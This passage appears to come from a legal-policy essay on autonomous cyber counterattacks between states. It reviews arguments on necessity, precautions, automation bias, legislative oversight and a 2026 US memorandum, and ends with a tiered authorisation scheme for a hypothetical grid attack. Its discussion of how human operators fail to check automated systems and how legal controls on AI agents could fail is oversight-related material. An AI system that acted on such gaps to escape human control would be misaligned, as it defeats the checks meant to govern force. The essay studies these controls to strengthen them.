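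Kleczkowska would not extend her argument to first strikes. A state would have to settle what counts as anticipatory self-defence, which data the weapon should consider, and how it could recognise a last resort when no attack had happened. She thinks AI might help assess a threat, but a person would have to authorise the force. If a weapon struck first on its own, she would treat the strike as the state's decision to start a conflict, though a fatal mistake or an unforeseen failure of the system supplying the data might excuse the state. On her view, then, state A could not lawfully trust its system to counterattack between day 0 and day 30, while the malware is dormant.

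### Precautions in exchange for leeway

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, Margulies (2020) accepts that autonomous software is brittle, biased and hard to explain, but asks what a state could do beforehand to deserve some trust.

Margulies begins with necessity. If a neighbour launches an all-out attack on the power grid, the victim may have no time to investigate whether its firewalls have held. He would let it rely on earlier tests of its defences to know which attacks blocking cannot stop. Where there is time, the state has to use it. If officials find infected emails at a power plant, they can warn the staff and search the network, so an immediate use of force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

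Margulies then proposes four precautions that a state should take where feasible. The most controversial is reconnaissance, or mapping a rival's networks before any attack. He argues that spying for this purpose is a duty as well as a right, because software deployed without it is "flying blind". In his example, a state plants software in a rival's government networks that monitors them, detects an attack as it begins, and strikes back on a similar scale.

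Such access would help with attribution, as it seems to have done after the Sony hack. But the planted software closely resembles the malware in the grid case. State B could say that its dormant program in state A's substations was a precaution of the kind Margulies recommends. He defends espionage as an international public good as long as it only copies data, and the software in his example does more than that.

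Coordination is easier to support. It means using several methods or sensors, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose software forced its nose down because of readings from a single sensor. Coordination resembles the two-sensor rule for missile warnings and, like that rule, fails if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

Repair requires a state that has damaged bystanders' networks to give them a software patch, possibly through a neutral body modelled on the Red Cross. Margulies concedes that this is the least practicable of his precautions and the furthest from existing law, and suggests that the other three might be enough. Even a good patch cannot undo harm done before it arrived.

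The last precaution is review. Independent experts would examine what the system did and vary its inputs to find out what drove its decision, and engineers would then retrain it. After a serious failure, the experts should also ask whether the state ought to use such software at all. Margulies notes that a war-crimes inquiry need not ask this about human soldiers, but autonomous software is too new to take for granted.

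A state that took these precautions would earn a "margin of appreciation", the European Court of Human Rights' term for the leeway it allows governments. Margulies finds something similar in a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to end Air France's service from Paris to Los Angeles. The arbitrators decided that this response was not "clearly disproportionate", because proportionality can only be judged approximately. Margulies would apply the same leeway to self-defence, so a state that had suffered a damaging cyberattack on one defence plant could hit several of the attacker's defence plants, but not its whole electricity grid.

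This is hard to reconcile with *Oil Platforms*, where the International Court of Justice left the defending state no discretion over necessity. The arbitration concerned a peaceful countermeasure, where an error might ground some aircraft. At most, it supports some leeway over the amount of force, which nobody can measure exactly, but it offers little support for leeway over whether force is needed at all. For example, if a test in March showed that isolation would fail, but engineers have since fixed the problem, the test cannot make force necessary in June.

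Margulies also makes a more modest claim, which this objection does not defeat. He admits that a legal duty to take the precautions would be new law, but argues that they already count as evidence. That seems right, because a state that can produce its test results, network maps and reviews will find it easier to prove that force was necessary. If force was unnecessary, the same records may help to show that the state's mistake was reasonable, which matters only if the law excuses reasonable mistakes.

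### The person who can stop it

Roscini wants a person to be able to interrupt the response once it has begun. This is a good safeguard for slow, reversible actions. An operator can end a ten-minute shutdown after two minutes, but cannot restore a turbine that the system has already wrecked. Deeks also warns that autonomous systems may act too fast for an operator to intervene meaningfully. Irreversible actions therefore need a person's approval before the system takes them.

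That person may approve whatever the screen recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, and some of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it about two thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Duty officers are trained for their work and these students were not, but training does not always help, since the US Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their software.

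Margulies also cites the two 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots struggled to regain control from the software. These seem a weaker example of excessive trust. Boeing had originally left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the pilots' ignorance of it may explain more than excessive trust does.

A government can measure automation bias in its own staff by inserting known false alarms into an operator's shifts and counting how many the operator rejects. An operator who approves 14 out of 20 catches only six, and the government could hardly call the strikes that operator approves human decisions. It could then give the operator more time or a separate source of data, which helped officers in the nuclear false alarms. It should also treat an operator's silence as a refusal.

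Leys would gain some of that time by having drone swarms absorb the first attack when no human life is at risk. The state could then weigh its response against actual rather than predicted harm. Leys also argues that a response that endangers people may be disproportionate if the attack threatens only machines. This argument is less settled, because the Tallinn Manual assumes that an attack on property alone can be an armed attack.

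State A could connect a dummy controller that looks like a substation's but operates nothing. If the malware orders the dummy to open a breaker, state A has good evidence that the attack is real before any customer loses power. However, an attacker who recognises the dummy will leave it alone, so a lack of malicious commands to it would not show that the real substations were safe.

### Who writes the rule

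If officials make the legal judgement when they write the rule, it matters who takes part in writing it. Many constitutions require parliament's consent before the government uses force, with an exception for sudden attacks. Deeks fears that automated cyber responses will shrink parliament's role even further. A system that responds within seconds leaves no time for a vote, and journalists have no war zone to visit afterwards.

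The exception for sudden attacks exists because there is no time to ask parliament. That may excuse a government that has to respond to a particular attack in 90 seconds, but it is a poor excuse for not consulting anyone about a rule that officials spent months drafting.

The US Congress has already authorised one kind of response in advance. Under a 2018 law, the president and the defence secretary can order action in foreign cyberspace against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks points out that a system relying on this law would have to determine that the attack came from one of those four states. Because the law names them, any other attacker knows whom to impersonate. The military must report such operations to congressional committees within 48 hours, but two automated systems could escalate a long way in that time.

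Legislators also need to understand what they are approving. According to Deeks, Congress struggled for months to see the classified presidential policy on offensive cyber operations. Even insiders can be confused. In 2013 the US government admitted that it had misdescribed a phone-records programme to a court, partly because different parts of the NSA did not share an understanding of how it worked. Smaller parliaments have fewer resources, and Hungary's defence committee, for example, had a budget of €4,000 in 2004.

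Deeks wants legislatures to specify where the military may use autonomous cyber tools, against whom, and with what foreseeable effects. Legislatures could also require reversible effects and hard stops on escalation. She also wants the government's diplomats and civilian lawyers to help write the standing rules, which could give them more influence than they have now because the drafting happens before the emergency.

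An American dispute supports her case. During the Obama administration, agencies argued for weeks about whether to warn host countries before sabotaging computer services that Islamic State used there. State A needs to answer the same question about state C. Weeks would be far too long once an attack has started, but state A can debate the question before it switches the system on.

### What governments have put in writing

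Official policy covers automated counterattack only in part. The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But both the 2012 version and the January 2023 revision exclude autonomous cyberspace systems. The directive's requirements for testing and senior review therefore do not apply to software that counterattacks over a network, although other rules, some of them classified, may apply. Leys adds that the 2012 version barely considers the law on starting a war.

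In December 2023 the UN General Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict. A year later it affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to AI in the military domain throughout a system's life. These resolutions do not bind states, and they contain no guidance on how to program a test of necessity. Some governments have made more specific promises about human control of nuclear weapons.

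The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that President Donald Trump signed on 12 August, deals with operations on foreign computers. It creates a programme under which vetted companies can act against foreign criminal groups. Baldoni's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) reports that every operation needs written approval from the government. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that the memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to reach the threshold of a use of force. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public cannot see all of its rules.

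Requiring written approval for every operation may still allow delegation, depending on what counts as one operation. If a single signature covers a month of disrupting a gang's servers, an AI agent could take thousands of steps under it. Just Security found nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents. It recommends testing them on simulated networks, having senior officials certify them, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

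The memorandum also makes a judgement about attribution in advance. Unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show that a group is connected to a foreign government, the programme treats it as a criminal target. Many state-backed hackers try hard to hide this connection, so a company could attack a foreign intelligence service by mistake.

Baldoni proposes that governments approve in advance some narrow, reversible measures within the defender's own systems, such as blocking connections, withdrawing passwords and isolating machines. Entering a computer that belongs to an adversary or a third country would need government authorisation. This distinction is sensible because defenders rarely need to know who is attacking to act within their own systems.

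*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed building legal controls into AI agents. A register would tie each agent to a responsible person or organisation. Contract-like code attached to the agent would check its acts against its permissions and the law in force at that moment. Revoking those permissions would end the agent's authority to act.

This would help with expired permissions and with acts that investigators cannot trace to anyone, but it would not supply the missing facts. The code could confirm that a minister's permission was still valid, but not that state C would have switched the server off if state A had asked. A hostile state would also have no reason to register its agents. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their design and practical testing among the open questions.

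### An authorisation for the grid case

State A could combine several of these ideas in one document and adopt it on day 0, after finding the malware. The times are illustrative.

| Level | Permitted action | Evidence needed | Time limit | Who approves | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive defence | Delete the malware, block the server, isolate substations | One match with the known malware or its command | Permission lasts 30 days | The grid's head of security, in advance | The malware can no longer reach the breakers |
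| Gathering information abroad | Trace the command and copy connection records, changing nothing | The same live command at two substations | Permission lasts 24 hours, each trace ten minutes | The head of the national cyber agency, in advance | The trace reaches a military or medical network, or a foreign computer slows down |
| Disruption abroad | Shut the server down once, reversibly | A breaker opening, at a real substation or the dummy; passive defence failing or endangering life; signs that the malware still needs the server; knowledge of what else the server does | Permission lasts 24 hours, the shutdown ten minutes | A minister approves the plan in advance; the duty officer approves the strike | The malware is gone, isolation becomes safe and effective, or the shutdown has an unplanned effect |
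| Damage or injury abroad | Nothing automatic; the system prepares options and saves evidence | An armed attack, proof of who is responsible, and no milder remedy | Set in each order | The head of government, with legal advice and any consent the constitution requires | The attack ends, or the Security Council takes effective measures |

The legal basis depends on the level. Passive defence needs no justification under international law. If state A shares France's view of sovereignty, it would need a justification even for the trace. It would justify the shutdown by pleading necessity, and only self-defence could justify the most severe level. State A would tell state C about a shutdown immediately and report every action abroad to a parliamentary committee within 48 hours.

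The authorisation would also change in a crisis. When state B masses troops on the border on day 12, permission to trace attacks abroad would lapse until a minister renewed it, because state B could mistake a trace for preparations to attack.

In the ordinary version of day 30, passive defence has succeeded by second 15. The evidence needed to justify disruption abroad never emerges, so the duty officer has no strike to approve. The system may spend ten minutes tracing the command, and officials can then telephone state C.

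In the hospital version, an AI agent is opening breakers one by one, and isolating the grid would cut power to patients on ventilators. At second 10, the system asks the duty officer to approve shutting down the server in state C. The officer can see that current has fallen at the first substation, that blocking has failed, and that the server has other uses, which are listed. If the officer approves, the system shuts the server down for ten minutes. If nobody answers by second 60, it isolates the grid, because losing the whole grid for days would be worse. Patients may die. Under the authorisation, state A accepts that risk within its own borders rather than let software strike another country without an officer's approval.

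The officer can't approve the strike if state A knows nothing about the server's other uses. This will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the server holds only the attacker's tools. State A could reduce that risk by looking for the server between day 0 and day 30 and asking state C about it. But if the server first appears when the command arrives, state A can't do this and has to manage without the shutdown.

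The minister's daily signature is another weak point, because a minister who has renewed the same plan every morning for four weeks may well sign it without reading it. State A could require the minister to write down what has changed since the day before in its relations with states B and C. If the minister forgets, the permission to disrupt lapses and the system can no longer shut the server down.
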